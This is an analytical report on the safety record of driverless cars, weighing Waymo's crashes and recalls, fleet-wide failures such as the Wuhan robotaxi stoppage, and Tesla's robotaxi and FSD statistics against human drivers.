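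Human-driven cars lose wheels too, but Waymo owns and maintains its cars, so it can't blame a careless owner. A person might notice unusual noise or vibration before a wheel comes off, whereas a driverless car needs software to detect these signs. It isn't known whether there were any such signs in Austin.

Doors caused more serious injuries in that review. In three of the 45 crashes, a passenger getting out of a Waymo opened a door into a passing cyclist or scooter rider. Two of those three were among the seven crashes with significant injuries. Waymo's cars are supposed to warn passengers when someone is approaching, but the warning may not always be loud enough. One injured cyclist sued Waymo, alleging that the passengers got no alert and that the car had parked illegally. Waymo denied the claim.

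Taxi passengers also injure cyclists by opening doors into their path, so driverless cars didn't create this problem. But a taxi driver can tell a passenger to wait. Without a driver, Waymo needs a better warning or a door that won't open into someone's path.

### How these errors compare with human ones

Waymo's software recalls, apart from the one for flooded roads, are listed below.

| Recall | Problem | Vehicles | Known collisions |
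|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Towed truck | 444 | 2 |
| June 2024 | Utility pole | 672 | 1 |
| May 2025 | Gates, chains and similar barriers | 1,212 | 16 |
| December 2025 | School buses | 3,067 | 0 |
| June 2026 | Freeway construction zones | 3,871 | None listed |
| November 2026 | Closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | 0 |
| November 2026 | Hand signals | 4,488 | At least 1 |

The recalls became larger mainly because the fleet grew, so the higher vehicle counts don't mean the errors became more serious. The known collisions are also a poor guide to the danger, because hitting a chain at low speed does little harm, while passing a school bus could kill a child, though it hasn't so far.

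The errors are rare for the number of miles driven. Waymo's cars drove roughly 24 million miles in the seven weeks when they received the 12 school bus citations, or about 2 million miles per citation. The true violation rate is probably higher, because many violations likely went unrecorded. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, but the recall report doesn't give those rates.

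Crash reports allow a better comparison. On the narrow count from the previous section, Waymo may have made a mistake in 8 of its 78 serious crashes between August 2025 and March 2026. Understanding AI estimates that Waymo's cars drove at least 100 million miles in that time. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers would have had about 377 injury crashes over 100 million miles. The 8 crashes equal about 2% of that number, and the 33 crashes on the very broad count equal about 9%.

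These percentages are approximate, because the 78 crashes include some in which an airbag deployed but no one was injured. They also exclude the errors around construction zones and school buses, which haven't caused serious crashes. Even so, the system's own mistakes appear to offset only a small part of the safety it gains by avoiding human ones.

Waymo's errors also repeat in a different way from human errors. A person who runs a red light while looking at a phone would probably have stopped on another day. Waymo's errors come from software that every car shares, so if one car misreads a row of cones, others are likely to misread it too. This may be why seven cars made the same mistake in the Bay Area on May 18.

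Shared software also makes the errors easier to correct. Waymo installed the school bus update in 12 days and the June construction update in 13. Nobody could retrain thousands of human drivers that quickly, and people still drive drunk despite decades of campaigns against it. But Waymo took eight weeks from the first known school bus incident to finish updating its cars, and they carried passengers past schools during that time.

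A quickly installed update may still not work. Cars continued to enter construction zones after the June recall, and NHTSA is investigating whether the same happened with school buses. To test a fix properly, Waymo would have to count how often its cars encounter a closed lane or a stopped bus and how often they respond correctly, before and after the update. A fall in reported incidents isn't enough, because the cars could have encountered fewer closures or Waymo could have taken them off the freeway.

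Updates can also create errors. The school bus problem came from a change Waymo made to improve how its cars predict other road users' behavior. A test that covers only the behavior engineers meant to change could miss such side effects, so engineers also have to rerun the old tests on each new version.

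## Could rare or fleet-wide failures still cancel the gain?

A hidden flaw would have to cause dozens of serious crashes to cancel Waymo's reduction in serious injuries, and a flaw that caused them steadily would already be obvious. Deaths are harder to judge, because Waymo's cars haven't driven enough miles to prove that they have fewer fatal crashes per mile than human drivers. The evidence is weakest on failures that affect many cars at once. Such failures have already stranded robotaxis in traffic in China and San Francisco, and mileage is a poor guide to how bad the next one could be.

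### Deaths so far

In the areas and years Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 0.022 per million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have had about 6 involvements in the 271 million miles Waymo's cars drove through June 2026.

Waymo's cars were in two fatal crashes during the period. Teoh and colleagues found none up to the end of 2024. Reyes (2026), a Texas injury lawyer, lists three from then until August 2026 in *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?*, but the third falls outside the period.

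| Crash | What the Waymo was doing | Who hit whom |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, January 2025 | Waiting at a red light, empty | A Tesla going 98 mph hit a line of stopped cars and killed someone in another car |
| Tempe, Arizona, September 2025 | Slowing to turn into a parking lot | A motorcycle hit the back of the Waymo, and a second car then hit the rider |
| Dallas, August 2026 | Slowing for a pedestrian, empty | An SUV hit the pedestrian and threw him into the Waymo |

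Another road user seems to have started all three crashes, although this is less certain for the one in Tempe. Waymo says its car had slowed to 8 mph when the motorcycle struck the car's left rear corner. Police later identified the driver of the second car in connection with a hit-and-run charge, but that doesn't explain why the motorcycle hit the Waymo.

In the Dallas crash, according to *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026), the Waymo was going about 24 mph when it detected a man stepping into the far side of the road about 150 feet ahead. It began to slow in case he crossed into its lane. An SUV going 35 mph in a 30 mph zone then hit the man from behind and threw him about 30 feet. He hit the left rear side of the Waymo, which had slowed to about 5 mph by then. These details come partly from Waymo, but they describe the early, gentle braking that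 a careful driver would use.

If 6 fatal crashes were expected, luck alone would produce 2 or fewer about 6% of the time. That suggests Waymo's cars have a lower fatal crash rate than human drivers, but doesn't establish it. Waymo's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 96% below the human rate to about 20% above it.

The expected number of fatal crashes may also be too high. The human data include fast roads that Waymo's cars seldom use, where crashes are more likely to kill. If human drivers would have had only 4 fatal crashes on Waymo's streets, cars that were no safer would still have 2 or fewer about 24% of the time.

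Including Dallas weakens the result further. If Waymo's cars kept driving at their spring 2026 pace, they would have covered about 305 million miles by the end of August. Human drivers would average 6.7 fatal crashes over that distance. If Waymo's cars had fatal crashes at the same rate, the chance of seeing 3 or fewer would be about 10%.

Fatal crashes also make up an unusually large share of Waymo's few serious crashes. Waymo's city rates imply that two of its three serious crashes happened in San Francisco and one around Phoenix, so the two fatal crashes are probably among those three. For human drivers, only about one serious crash in ten is fatal. Three crashes are too few to prove a pattern, but one is plausible because Waymo's cars avoid most of the serious crashes that a good driver can avoid, which leaves extreme cases such as the 98 mph Tesla.

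More of these cases will come as the fleet grows. The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection* describes one in Phoenix in November 2026. A car traveling at speed hit a stopped Waymo and pushed it into another Waymo, and one person had life-threatening injuries. A death in that crash would add two to Waymo's total of fatal-crash involvements, because involvement rates count each vehicle in a crash separately.

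### The rule of three

Even if Waymo's cars have never started a fatal crash, their true rate of starting them isn't zero. A shortcut called the rule of three gives an upper limit. If fatal crashes happen at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of having none in *N* miles is

chance of none = e^(−*rN*)

If the true rate is *r* events per mile, the chance of seeing no events in *N* miles falls to 5% when *rN* is about 3. So after *N* miles without an event, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3 ÷ *N*. For Waymo, *N* is 271.3 million, which gives an upper limit of about 1.1 fatal crashes started per 100 million miles.

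Human drivers are involved in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. They were the primary contributor in about 53% of their crashes, by the estimate earlier in this report. If the same share applies to fatal crashes, they start about 1.2 per 100 million miles. Waymo's upper limit is just below that, so its record barely supports the claim that its cars start fewer fatal crashes than people do.

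That conclusion also depends on who started the Tempe crash. If investigators decided that the Waymo did, the upper limit would rise to about 1.7 per 100 million miles, which is higher than the human rate.

If Waymo drove a billion miles without starting a fatal crash, the upper limit on its rate of such crashes would fall to 0.3 per 100 million miles, about a quarter of the human rate. At its spring 2026 pace, Waymo would reach a billion miles in about three and a half years, or sooner if the fleet keeps growing.

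Waymo also points out that its cars are designed to avoid the leading causes of fatal crashes, including speeding and impaired or distracted driving. That is a good reason to expect fewer deaths, even before the cars have driven enough miles to prove it. But this reasoning covers only human errors, and a fatal error that only a computer would make might not have happened yet.

### How bad would a hidden flaw have to be?

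Waymo's cars have had 3 serious crashes, compared with about 58 expected of human drivers over the same distance. To cancel that gain, a flaw would have to cause 55 more, or one every 4.9 million miles. At the rate Waymo was driving in spring 2026, that is three or four a month. Even if the human benchmark were twice as high as it should be, the flaw would still have to cause 26 more.

Companies have to report such crashes, so crashes from a flaw this common would already be in the data. The flaw could stay hidden only if something rare triggers it.

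The gain would be much easier to erase for deaths. Waymo's apparent gain is four fewer fatal crashes, so four more would erase it, and those could all happen on one very bad day.

### Why many cars could fail together

Human drivers' errors are mostly independent, so the number of crashes changes little from month to month. Waymo's cars share software, maps, communication networks and a pool of remote staff, so a fault in any of these can affect many cars on the same day.

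A shared fault also makes past mileage less informative. Suppose the software would fail badly in a strong earthquake. If none has occurred, 271 million miles of driving include no test of that fault, and neither would ten times as many miles over the same years. For this kind of failure, it is more useful to count the years, or how often the trigger has occurred.

At the pace of spring 2026, Waymo's cars drive about 200 million miles a year and have about 40 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would. A fleet-wide failure would have to cause roughly 40 serious crashes to cancel a year's gain. The June 2026 recall covered 3,871 cars, which is a reasonable estimate of the fleet's size at that time.

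| How often a fleet-wide failure happens | Serious crashes per failure that would cancel the gain | Share of the fleet, at one crash per car |
|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 40 | 1% |
| Once in 10 years | 400 | 10% |
| Once in 100 years | 4,000 | More than the whole fleet |

A fleet-wide failure that happened once a century couldn't cancel the gain even if every car crashed, but a yearly one could if it caused serious crashes in only 1% of the cars.

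Waymo's history is too short to show which row is realistic. Its public driverless service began in 2020, so it has run for about six years without a failure of this kind. By the rule of three, that record excludes only failures that happen more often than about once every two years. Even that limit is optimistic, because the fleet was tiny for the first few years. The case against a catastrophic failure therefore has to rest mostly on the system's design, including what a car does when something it depends on stops working.

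### Wuhan and San Francisco

On the evening of March 31, 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service began stopping in the middle of roads in Wuhan, China. In a Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune (2026), a traffic officer put the number at 100 or more. Caixin Global (2026) reported that the stoppage stranded some passengers on an expressway and led to minor collisions. Apollo Go had more than 1,000 cars in the city, so roughly a tenth of them may have stopped.

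Police blamed a "system malfunction" and reported no injuries, according to AP. One passenger told Chinese media that nobody came, despite an on-screen message that help would arrive within five minutes.

凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), published 100 days after the failure, gives a more specific cause. The cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a rule to stop where they were. Several drivers then rear-ended stopped cars, and one passenger was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours. Apollo Go had still not published the cause by September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

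If the Chinese account is right, the cars did what Baidu had designed them to do. Stopping when the connection is lost is sensible on a quiet street but dangerous in a fast lane, and worse when a hundred cars do it together. A draft of a mandatory Chinese standard, completed in June, would require cars to handle such a loss safely without remote help.

The mass stop in Wuhan gives a rough idea of how much harm such a failure could do. If 100 cars stopped and nobody was hurt, the rule of three puts the chance of an injury crash below about 3% per stopped car. At that risk, a stop of all 3,871 Waymos would cause up to about 116 injury crashes. That would be a disaster in a single evening, but only 14% of the 841 injury crashes that Waymo estimates its cars have avoided.

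That ceiling could be too low. The 100 stops all happened on one evening, so they aren't independent tests. A fleet that stopped on freeways would also face more danger. The report of no injuries may also be incomplete. Steven Shladover, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Understanding AI that Chinese censors remove public posts about crashes and other problems with automated vehicles.

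A mass failure can also do harm by taking safer cars off the road. China stopped authorizing robotaxis for several months after Wuhan and resumed only in July (San Vicente, 2026, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents*). If a fleet prevents 40 serious crashes a year, about 13 more would happen during a four-month suspension, assuming that people make the same trips in ordinary cars.

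Waymo had a similar problem in December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights. According to an unnamed industry source cited by FintecDaily, Waymo's cars stopped in place as a precaution. The account mentions no collisions, but it is second-hand and doesn't give the number of cars that stopped.

A blackout, for example, can affect many junctions at once. Human drivers usually treat a dark traffic light as a stop sign. A robotaxi that is unsure may ask remote staff for help, and a support system that easily handles occasional requests can fail when many arrive together. Suppose 1,000 cars each need one minute of help every hour. Seventeen people could just keep up if the requests were evenly spread, but if they all came at the same moment, the last car would wait nearly an hour.

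More staff would shorten the wait, but nobody can keep enough people on duty to help every car at once. A better solution is a car that can cross a junction when the traffic lights are out, or at least get out of the traffic lane, without human help.

### Hacking

A hacker could also use one weakness to cause many crashes. Ordinary faults appear at random times and mostly in ordinary places, but an attacker can choose rush hour, or wait until thousands of cars share the weakness. Years without a successful attack are therefore weak evidence that the next attempt will fail.

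The damage would depend on what the attacker could control. Cutting off the network might cause something like the incident in Wuhan. Sending false advice through the remote assistance system would be more dangerous if the cars followed it without checking it against their own sensors. An attacker who could install software would be the most dangerous, because the channel that lets Waymo fix every car in two weeks could also spread a malicious change.

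Engineers can reduce these risks by making each car reject software without a valid digital signature, installing updates on a few cars first, and keeping emergency braking separate from anything connected to the internet. An outside team could test these protections by attacking them, and crash statistics can't replace that test.

### Do old miles vouch for new software?

Waymo's totals combine all the software versions its cars have used. The company argues that splitting the miles by version would leave too few crashes in each group. Safety researchers similarly pool different manufacturers' versions of automatic emergency braking. But the latest miles matter most because passengers ride with today's software.

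By Waymo's count, its cars had 3 serious crashes through December 2025, compared with about 38 expected for human drivers. By June 2026 there were still 3, with 58 expected. So Waymo's cars apparently had no serious crashes in the most recent 100 million miles, where human drivers would have had about 20. Their recent rate is probably below 15% of the human rate, by the rule of three. A late police report could still add a crash to the count.

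Atlanta is a better test of whether the results carry over to a new city. In their first 8.6 million miles there, Waymo's cars had 87% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, about 7 compared with 56. Most of what the software learned elsewhere evidently still worked in Atlanta.

But Atlanta resembles Waymo's other cities in some important ways, such as having little snow. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to places where Waymo has not driven. The record is even less informative about freeways, and the closed-lane recalls show that the cars can make different errors on a different kind of road.

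If a software update made its cars less safe, Waymo would notice a rise in injury crashes much sooner than a rise in deaths. Suppose an update to the whole fleet made the cars only as safe as human drivers. At about 17 million miles a month, there would be about 64 injury crashes in the first month instead of 11, so the problem would be obvious within days. There would also be three or four serious crashes that month, compared with roughly one every five months before. But fatal crashes would rise to only about one every three months, so it could take eight months without one to show that the death rate was still below the human rate.

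Waymo therefore can't rely on crashes to judge whether a release is safe. It tests each candidate before installing it and compares the results with limits it set in advance. The tests cover the vehicle's design, its driving and how Waymo runs the service.

Waymo also has a safety case, a structured argument that its system is safe enough to drive without a human driver. Waymo divides the general claim that the system poses no unreasonable risk into claims about particular hazards, and for each hazard it has to give a standard and evidence that the system meets it. For example, the safety case could include a claim that a car that loses its network connection on a freeway will leave the traffic lane, supported by tests in which engineers cut the connection.

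Testing is the right kind of evidence for rare failures because engineers can create a blackout or a lost connection without waiting for a real one. However, they can test only the hazards they think of. The update behind the school bus errors passed Waymo's approval process, so a release can pass and still be dangerous.

Waymo's low crash rates over years and many software releases are good evidence that its tests catch most of the errors that would cause ordinary crashes. They are much weaker evidence of how the cars would handle a lost network, a citywide blackout or an attack, because the cars have met few of these. Waymo could strengthen the case by publishing how its cars performed in the San Francisco blackout and by letting outside engineers repeat its tests on new software.

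## Does the answer hold for other companies and for supervised systems?

The answer doesn't automatically hold for other companies. Waymo's low crash rate comes from its own software, sensors and choice of roads, and another company's cars could do much worse. Tesla's robotaxis in Austin seem to have caused several times as many minor crashes per mile as Waymo's cars. When a human supervises the car, as with Tesla's FSD (Supervised), no one can tell from the crash record what the software did and what the driver did.

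### Cruise, Zoox and May Mobility

Cruise is the closest comparison to Waymo because it also ran a large driverless service. In a study for IIHS, Teoh and colleagues counted 41 driverless Cruise crashes that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported to the police. They judged that the Cruise car was the primary contributor in 6 of them and might have been in another 3, which together make 22%. The same combined count for Waymo was 10 of 64 crashes, or 16%.

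With so few crashes, a gap of six percentage points could easily be due to chance. The percentages also aren't crash rates, because they depend partly on how often other drivers hit the cars.

We can't compare the rates because the study doesn't have Cruise's mileage, but we can work out how far Cruise would have had to drive to match human drivers. In San Francisco, where Cruise had 32 of its 41 crashes, human drivers had 2.40 crash involvements per million miles. Cruise would have needed about 13 million driverless miles there to match that rate. For comparison, Waymo drove 13.5 million miles in San Francisco in all of 2024. Cruise ended its driverless service in October 2023, after a crash in which one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

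There is even less evidence on Zoox. The study includes 53 Zoox incidents, 10 of them possibly serious enough to report, but none that the researchers could identify as driverless. The study doesn't list May Mobility, which runs automated shuttles and taxis, separately. All companies other than Waymo, Cruise and Zoox had 54 incidents between them, 10 of them possibly reportable.

Zoox and May Mobility give NHTSA detailed descriptions of their crashes, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes*. These descriptions let researchers judge who caused each crash. But only Waymo publishes its full driverless mileage, so nobody outside the other companies can calculate comparable crash rates for them.

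Crash counts are also missing for Chinese fleets. NHTSA's reporting order doesn't cover driving in China, and posts about crashes are censored, so a lack of bad news is weak evidence of safety. The Wuhan shutdown proves that one serious kind of failure can happen there, but we can't use it to estimate how often Baidu's cars crash on an ordinary day.

### "Four times the human rate"

Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in Austin in June 2025, with an employee called a safety monitor in each car. By mid-January 2026 the cars had been in 14 reported crashes. *Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026) cites Electrek's estimate of one crash every 57,000 miles, based on about 800,000 miles of driving.

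News stories reported this as "four times" or "eight times" the human crash rate. The two numbers come from different benchmarks for human drivers, as Gioino (2026) explains in *By Tesla's own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse*. Tesla's benchmark is one minor collision every 229,000 miles, and NHTSA's is one crash every 500,000 miles.

The NHTSA benchmark counts crashes rather than crashed vehicles, so comparing a single fleet with it makes the fleet look worse than it should. The table also includes a fairer benchmark, the national rate of 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

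| Human benchmark | Expected in 800,000 miles | Tesla's 14 crashes, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| One police-reported crash per 500,000 miles | 1.6 | 8.8 |
| 3.3 vehicles in police-reported crashes per million miles | 2.6 | 5.3 |
| One minor collision per 229,000 miles (Tesla's figure) | 3.5 | 4.0 |

The larger problem is that the 14 crashes include bumps that human drivers would never report to the police. The same method would also make Waymo look worse than human drivers, even though its cars have far fewer injury crashes. Waymo's 372 driverless crashes in the IIHS study come to one every 135,000 miles, a rate 1.7 times Tesla's figure for human drivers.

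In the IIHS study, only 22% of the incidents were serious enough that a person might have reported them. That percentage of Tesla's 14 incidents would be about 3. From the descriptions Tesla later released, a stricter reader might count 5: the two with injuries and the three involving a bus, a tow truck and a trailer. Human drivers in Austin would have had about 2.8 reportable crashes over the same distance, so Tesla's rate was between about equal to the human rate and nearly double it. With so few crashes, chance could have a large effect, and the true rate could be from about a fifth of the human rate to four times it.

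The mileage is uncertain as well. Gioino describes the 800,000 miles as paid miles. If that figure leaves out driving without passengers, Tesla's true crash rate was lower, because the 14 crashes include at least 7 with no passenger in the car. But the monitors may have prevented some crashes by intervening, so the software alone might have done worse.

### Who started Tesla's crashes

Until May 2026, Tesla redacted the description of every robotaxi crash it reported. It then released the descriptions of all 17 crashes from July 2025 to March 2026, which include the 14 above. *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026) reproduces summaries of them. Most of the crashes happened at low speed, and the average speed was 5.9 mph.

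| Who or what started the crash | First 14 crashes | All 17 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another road user | 6 | 8 | Six hit a stationary Tesla, one hit a Tesla creeping forward, and one reversed into a moving Tesla |
| A dog | 1 | 1 | It ran into the junction |
| Tesla's system | 6 | 6 | The car hit a chain, a trailer hitch, a parked tow truck, a pole and, in two crashes, a curb |
| A remote operator | 1 | 2 | The operator drove into a fence or a construction barricade |

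The split involves some judgment. In one of the curb crashes, uneven pavement had already punctured a tire, so the road was partly responsible. Alvarez's list counts the 27 mph animal collision, whose description Tesla had originally redacted, among the crashes in which Tesla's system hit something. But the car had slowed and steered left before the dog ran into its bumper, and the dog ran off afterwards.

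Tesla's system or its remote operators therefore started 8 of the 17 crashes, or 47%. Across all the companies in the IIHS study, the automated car was or might have been the primary contributor in 10% of reported incidents. Part of that gap probably comes from a June 2025 change in reporting rules that lets companies leave out some minor crashes in which another driver hit their car.

Comparing rates avoids that problem. Tesla was responsible for seven of its first 14 crashes. Two of those seven happened in or entering parking lots, and the IIHS study would mostly exclude such crashes. Without them, Tesla was responsible for about 6 crashes per million miles. If Waymo was responsible for 10% to 16% of its 7.4 reported crashes per million miles, its rate was about 1. Even if Tesla's cars drove as many empty miles as Waymo's do in California, Tesla's rate would be several times Waymo's.

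These were mostly scrapes, so they don't prove that Tesla's cars are more likely to kill someone. But a careful driver usually avoids such errors, and Tesla's cars made them with a safety monitor on board.

### Tesla's cars without monitors

Tesla began removing the monitors from its robotaxis on January 22, 2026. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company, analyzed federal reports through September. It counted 43 robotaxi crashes since July 2025, including 24 in driverless cars. Those cars had driven nearly 2 million miles, or about 12 reported crashes per million miles.

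That is lower than the roughly 17 per million miles in the early period with monitors, but the difference could be chance, and Tesla has changed its software and where it operates, so the drop doesn't show that monitors made things worse. Motorhead counted 9 driverless crashes in August and 6 in September, up from 3 a month over the previous three months. Without monthly mileage, we can't tell how much of the increase came from a growing fleet.

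Injuries would be a better test. Motorhead mentions one injury among the 24 driverless crashes, and the injured person went to the hospital. If that was the only injury, Tesla did better than human drivers in Austin, who would have had about 2.8 injury crashes over 2 million miles by the IIHS rate, or 6.5 by Waymo's benchmark. But one injury crash when 2.8 are expected could easily be luck.

Even an injury report can describe an event that most people wouldn't call a crash. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* describes a car that drove over a pothole in Dallas at about 29 mph in September 2026. A passenger claimed to have sought medical care, so the federal record lists it as a minor injury with hospitalization.

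Some of Tesla's most recent crashes involve the Cybercab, which it designed as a robotaxi. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) describes eight crashes by November, four driverless and four with a human supervisor. They range from hitting a pothole at 5 mph to a 53 mph collision in Florida, for which Tesla listed the injuries as unknown. Without mileage, these eight crashes aren't enough to calculate a rate, and the supervised cars should be counted separately.

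Another difference is that Tesla's remote operators can steer, brake and accelerate the car, while Waymo's remote staff advise it. Motorhead counted five crashes with a remote Tesla operator in control, and in at least four of them the car had stopped or couldn't continue by itself. None of the more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox since 2021 describes such a crash.

Loynds notes that every remote takeover in the crash reports ended in a collision, but companies don't file these reports for takeovers that go well. Electrek (2026) points out that Tesla doesn't disclose how often its operators intervene, so outsiders can't calculate how risky a takeover is. The crashes still belong in Tesla's total because the service relies on these operators when the software gets stuck.

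In September, NHTSA received a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the posted speed limits in active school zones. NHTSA (2026) opened a review in October to decide whether to investigate. The review covers about 1,000 vehicles, with four reported incidents and no crashes. The allegation is unproven, but speeding near schools would reduce the benefit of the cars' quick reactions.

### How Tesla calculates its claim for FSD (Supervised)

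Most Teslas that use the company's driving software are privately owned cars with a driver who must watch the road. Tesla claims that cars using FSD (Supervised) have one-ninth as many major collisions per mile as human drivers. TechRadar's *Tesla hails the arrival of its first Cybercab* gives a human benchmark of one major collision every 699,000 miles. At one-ninth that rate, cars using FSD (Supervised) would have one about every 6.3 million miles.

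In June 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to examine Tesla's safety claims after a Reuters investigation. Their letter, which Senator Markey's office (2026) published, lists four flaws in the method:

- Tesla counts its own crashes only if an airbag deployed, but compares them with federal data on crashes in which a vehicle was towed, a broader group.
- It compares its cars with all the cars on US roads, which are older on average and have fewer safety features.
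- It counts a crash only if FSD was on at impact or in the five seconds before it. NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds.
- It relies on data that the cars send automatically, which may never arrive if a severe crash destroys the equipment.

The first flaw could have a large effect. If half of all towed vehicles had an airbag deployment, a car no safer than average would look twice as safe by Tesla's method. The second flaw probably has a smaller effect. In Swiss Re's insurance data, drivers of newer cars had roughly 15% to 20% fewer liability claims than drivers in general, which would make a car look at most 1.25 times as safe.

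Correcting for both would reduce "nine times" to about 3.6 times. That is still a big difference, but the 50% is invented, and the effects of the other two flaws are unknown. If the software steers toward a barrier and the driver takes over eight seconds before the crash, Tesla leaves the crash out. The 30-second rule can produce the opposite error by including a crash that the driver caused after switching the software off.

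Drivers also choose when to use the software. They may turn it on for an easy highway trip and off in heavy snow or a confusing construction zone. Crashes in the hard conditions then count against human driving, even if the software would have done worse.

Comparing Teslas with other Teslas would avoid the problem of older cars. Gioino reports that for the second quarter of 2025, Tesla claimed one crash every 6.69 million miles with its driver assistance on, and about one every 963,000 miles without it. But this comparison doesn't account for drivers using the system on easier roads. A fair test would compare the same drivers on the same roads in similar weather, with the system on and off.

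The recent trend is unclear for a similar reason. Motorhead counted 950 crashes in which an airbag deployed among Teslas using driver assistance in the first nine months of 2026, about 2.7 times as many as a year earlier. Drivers also used the system more, including on city streets. Motorhead argues that crashes grew faster than mileage, which would mean the crash rate rose, but the count includes Tesla's simpler Autopilot as well as FSD.

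### Red lights and fatal crashes

NHTSA opened an investigation of Tesla's FSD on October 7, 2025, after cars using it ran red lights and drove against the direction of traffic. The investigation covers an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles and began with 58 reports, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries (NHTSA, 2025). In December, NHTSA asked Tesla for data to assess how well FSD detects and responds to signals, signs and lane markings.

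By then the agency had identified at least 80 violations, 62 of them from owners' complaints, according to 32cars.ru's *NHTSA widens investigation into Tesla's FSD after 80 traffic-law violations*. The investigation was still active in spring 2026, when CBT News listed it among several investigations into Tesla's cars.

We can't tell from the 80 violations whether FSD runs red lights more often than people do. Drivers probably don't report most of its mistakes, especially when they brake in time, and people run red lights too. But the reports do show that FSD sometimes runs red lights, an error Waymo's system never made in the Chandler simulations, and that supervision doesn't always prevent a crash when it does.

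A separate investigation concerns fog, sun glare and other conditions that reduce visibility. NHTSA opened it in October 2024 and has since upgraded it to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. The agency had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal.

More fatal crashes with driver assistance on came to light in 2026. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Teslas had a record 236 reported driver-assistance crashes in July, four of them fatal. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes a highway crash that killed a man. *Data confirms Autopilot/FSD was active in crash that killed a mother* (Lambert, 2026) covers a car that left an Alabama highway.

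*Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) described two fatal crashes in which Teslas were stationary in active lanes. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported three more fatal crashes. Some of these articles may cover the same crashes, so their totals can't be added.

NHTSA's rule counts a system as "engaged" if it was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. The driver may have taken over in that time, so the software didn't necessarily cause the crash. In the two crashes with stationary cars, the cars might have stopped because the software braked for no reason or because the driver was ill. Tesla redacted the explanation from both reports.

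### What the human supervisor hides

In a supervised system, the driver and the software can each prevent crashes by correcting the other's mistakes. The driver might brake when FSD starts to drive through a red light, and FSD might keep the car in its lane when the driver looks away. Crash totals don't include the crashes prevented in either way.

Supervision can also get worse as the software improves. Drivers who have to correct the car every few minutes have a reason to watch the road, but they may stop paying attention after a month without needing to intervene. In Uber's fatal 2018 crash, even a paid safety driver was looking at a phone. The invented numbers below show how this decline in attention can hide a large difference between two systems, assuming every error the supervisor misses leads to a crash.

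| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous errors per million miles | 100 | 10 |
| Share that the supervisor misses | 1% | 10% |
| Crashes per million miles with a supervisor | 1 | 1 |
| Crashes per million miles without one | 100 | 10 |

System B makes a tenth as many errors as System A, but its supervisors miss ten times as large a share of them, so the two systems have the same crash rate. Without supervisors, System A would crash ten times as often as System B. A good supervised record therefore doesn't prove that a car can drive safely by itself, and a bad one may be partly due to drivers trusting the software too much.

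The supervisor also makes it hard to measure how well the software handles other people's mistakes. If another car cuts in and the Tesla brakes, the company's data could show whether the software or the driver braked first, but the public crash reports can't, because they include only the situations that neither handled in time.

Tesla could make its supervised record much more informative by publishing how often drivers take over and why. Researchers could then simulate what the car would have done if the driver had not taken over, as Waymo did in 2020 for takeovers by its own safety drivers. They would also need data on where drivers were looking, because a mistake that an attentive person corrects in a test may lead to a crash when an ordinary owner is reading a text message.

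## Is fewer crashes overall enough, or do the system's own errors count for more?

Fewer crashes overall is a good reason to let driverless cars on the road, but it doesn't excuse a company from fixing an error it knows about. Critics of judging the cars by total crashes mainly argue that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one, or that a lower total can be unfair if the remaining risk falls on different people.

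Suppose a driverless fleet prevents ten deaths a year that human drivers would have caused, but causes one that no careful driver would have caused, for example by passing a stopped school bus. Nine fewer people die each year, but the person the fleet kills would probably have lived if people had been driving.

### Counting deaths

If only the number of deaths matters, a self-driving fleet that reduces deaths overall should operate. *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, a law article, opens with the question of whether readers would rather be run over by a self-driving car or by a human driver. Someone who cares only about the number of deaths would have no preference.

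The best-known study in favor of judging driverless cars by total deaths is *The Enemy of Good*, which Nidhi Kalra and David Groves wrote in 2017 for RAND, a US research organization. They compared allowing the cars once they are 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. In the long run, waiting never led to fewer deaths, and in some cases it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

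RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 futures they modeled:

| | Early launch | Late launch |
|---|---|---|
| Year the cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch | 10% safer than the average driver | Almost perfect |
| Time until they drive 80% of US miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

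Driverless cars that are 10% safer than human drivers would save few lives at first. More than 37,000 people died on US roads in 2016. If driverless cars did 1% of the driving and were 10% safer, they would prevent about 37 deaths a year. If they did 80% of the driving and were 90% safer, they would prevent about 27,000. Launching early therefore helps mostly by bringing about that later stage sooner.

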